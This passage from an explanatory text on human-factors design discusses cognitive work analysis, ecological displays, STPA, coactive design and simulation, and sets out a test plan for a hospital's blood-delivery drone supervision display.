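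St-Cyr, Jamieson and Vicente (2013), in *Ecological interface design and sensor noise*, gradually increased the noise in some sensors of a simulated heating and water-flow process. At every noise level, people using the ecological display reached their targets significantly faster than people using a conventional one. Sensor noise therefore does not necessarily cancel the benefit of an ecological display, at least for controlling a process.

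Finding the cause of a failure may depend more on the sensors. In experiments that varied the number of sensors, people diagnosed failures best with an ecological display and a full set of sensors, but the difference between displays depended on how adequate the sensors were. Designers should therefore list the sensors behind each graphic and check how it would look if one of them failed. If a wrong reading would produce a normal-looking picture, the display needs an independent measurement, such as the one radar provides in air traffic control.

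### Time, workload and the effort of learning

Because an abstraction hierarchy leaves out timing, two designs based on the same hierarchy could demand very different amounts of attention. Lau and colleagues measured workload and then statistically removed its influence from the performance scores to study problem solving on its own. Their operators reported less workload with the advanced and ecological displays than with the traditional one, so the adjustment probably does not hide a serious workload problem with the newer displays. Someone deciding how many drones to fly still needs to see the unadjusted results.

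CWA is also hard to learn. Naikar's solution is better guidance, because the founding books deliberately concentrated on concepts. Reitsma and colleagues instead looked to a related method, Applied Cognitive Work Analysis, which they compared with EID for designing a decision aid for pilots. They preferred its functional model because it was more flexible and easier to extend, and they found its steps from model to display requirements clearer. They compared how well the methods worked for designers, but not how well pilots performed with the resulting designs.

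### What industry can reasonably be asked to prove

Naikar defends the use of CWA for more than displays by arguing that industrial projects seldom have the time or money for experiments. A proper comparison would require several teams of analysts, several finished designs and a simulator to test them in. Other design methods in industry rarely get such tests either, so it would be unfair to reject only CWA for lacking them. Naikar therefore judges industrial projects by whether the analysis changed what the customer did (impact) and whether it contributed something that standard methods did not (uniqueness).

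These criteria are sensible for choosing a method, because an analysis that nobody uses is a waste of money, but they are poor evidence that a design works. A customer can adopt a bad recommendation, and a requirement can be unique because it is unnecessary. The airborne early warning team design met both criteria even though nobody had tested it. Naikar accepts that experiments are still necessary and suggests they may have to be done in research settings.

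In 2008 Lau and colleagues reported that the nuclear industry had not widely adopted ecological displays, partly because few experiments resembled real plant operation. Even many small laboratory studies are therefore unlikely to persuade a drone operator or a hospital to adopt such displays.

### Other methods for designing supervision

Designers can also use methods that concentrate on matters CWA treats only lightly. Three of them are particularly relevant to supervision.

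Coactive design, developed by Matthew Johnson and colleagues, concerns how people and machines depend on each other. The analyst lists the capacities that each task requires and judges whether each team member can supply them alone, can do so but unreliably, can only contribute, or cannot help at all. The analyst then works out what team members must observe and predict about each other, and how they must be able to direct each other. In the blood service, software can estimate a drone's range but may not account for an aged battery. The maintenance technician knows the battery's condition, so the software needs a way to accept the technician's correction. The diagram of work organisation possibilities might list both the software and a person as able to check the reserve without showing that each does it better with the other's help.

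Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson, starts from losses that nobody wants, such as a drone hitting someone or a patient not getting blood. The analyst draws the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to whom and what feedback comes back. For each command, the analyst considers four ways it could cause harm:

- Nobody gives it when it is necessary.
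- Somebody gives it when it is dangerous.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or continues too long.

For instance, a command to return to the hospital is dangerous if it arrives after the drone has passed the last point of safe return. The analyst then looks for causes of the late command, such as an old wind reading or a supervisor who is on the phone. A work domain model includes the wind and the battery, but building one does not require the analyst to check the commands this way. STPA is less useful for finding new ways to reach a goal, such as using the van.

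STPA also depends on the analyst. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors* (2021) examines whether analysts using STPA and two other methods repeated their own findings and whether those findings matched a reference. The researchers used signal detection theory, which separates missed risks from false alarms. CWA researchers could test a work domain model in the same way, since too many entries cause different problems for a designer than too few.

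Computational simulation, as in Pritchett, Kim and Feigh's 2014 work on the airliner flight deck, adds the timing of events. Designers can look for moments when one actor has too much to do, has to wait for another or keeps being interrupted. If three of the invented drones need a diversion at the same moment and the supervisor spends 60 seconds on each, the third waits two minutes before the supervisor looks at it. At 20 m/s, it flies another 2.4 km in that time. The simulation is only as accurate as its assumptions about how long people take and what they do first, so designers should measure these with real people.

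| Method | Main contribution | When to add it to CWA |
|---|---|---|
| Coactive design | How team members can help each other, and what they must be able to see and direct | When people and software share a task or hand it over |
| STPA | Commands that could cause harm, and their causes | Before anyone uses a system that could injure people |
| Simulation | Delays, interruptions and peaks in workload | When several events can coincide and designers have measured task times |

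For the blood service, the team could reasonably start with the top three levels of the abstraction hierarchy, so that it considers the van and the other alternatives. It could then use STPA on the flight commands, draw an interdependence table for the few tasks that people and software share, and simulate a windy afternoon. Using every method in full on every function would probably take more time than the hospital has, and the team would still need to test the design with people.

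### A test plan for the blood service

A first trial with about ten people can reveal confusing colours and missing constraints, as the Delft drone studies did. To find out whether the display improves supervision, the hospital needs a larger test with a comparison.

**Comparison displays.** One group should use the best ordinary display, with a map, battery charge, wind speed and alarms. A second should use the ecological display, and a third should get the ecological information as text and numbers. If the second and third groups do equally well, the benefit comes from the information, not the graphics, and the hospital can save money on graphics. All three groups need the same amount of training and the same software behind the display.

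The test should include failures that the designers did not foresee. They should not write all the test events themselves, because they would naturally choose problems that their display can show. Engineers from another drone operator could prepare some in secret, such as a flooded landing pad or a battery with the wrong label. The test should also include ordinary days and faults that have a procedure, to check that the new display does not slow routine work.

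**Faulty automation.** Participants in the Delft experiment on air traffic advice had reason to expect errors. In the hospital test, the software should work well for a long time before making one plausible mistake, such as sending out a drone based on an old wind reading, so that participants have less reason to expect it. The screen also needs a separate button for taking control, which the air traffic experiment lacked.

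Rare mistakes produce little data. If half the supervisors notice the mistake with one display and 80 per cent with another, the researchers need about 40 people with each display for an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result. Few hospitals could find that many supervisors. The researchers could recruit from several drone services, or give each person several different faults over a number of days, although people will become more suspicious after the first fault.

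The transfusion nurse, the van driver and somebody at each clinic should take part in the tests, using the phones and screens they would have at work. A supervisor who works alone and gets instant answers from a researcher will seem to have much more time than a real one. In some runs, the only person at a clinic who can change a battery should be away.

**Measures.** The researchers should record detection, diagnosis and recovery separately, because a display can help with one and not the others. The example in the table is a wind sensor that has frozen at a low reading.

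| Stage | What to record | A good result in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Time from the start of the failure until someone mentions or acts on it; false alarms on ordinary days | The supervisor notices that drones are flying more slowly over the ground than the wind reading implies |
| Diagnosis | Whether the explanation is correct, and what evidence the person used | The supervisor blames the sensor and not the batteries |
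| Recovery | Time until every drone has a safe plan; charge on landing; condition of the blood and time of delivery | Waiting drones stay on the ground, and the urgent box goes by van |

Computer logs can supply most of the timing data, but people have to judge the explanations. *Inter-rater reliability of query/probe-based techniques for measuring situation awareness* found that experts in a nuclear simulator study agreed only moderately on the correct answers to questions about the state of the plant, even though the questions seemed straightforward. Two experts should therefore independently score each explanation, using a transcript that does not reveal which display the supervisor used. They should judge recovery by its outcome, so that supervisors get credit for a safe solution that nobody had written down.

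The team should also measure workload minute by minute during the windy runs, when several drones may need help at once. Before the first session, it should decide which results would stop the launch. For example, the hospital might refuse to use a display that speeds up detection but leads supervisors to land more drones below the required reserve.

Supervisors should repeat part of the test after several months at work, when they have developed shortcuts and grown used to good advice. They should also repeat it after any major software update, with some failures that neither they nor the programmers have seen before.
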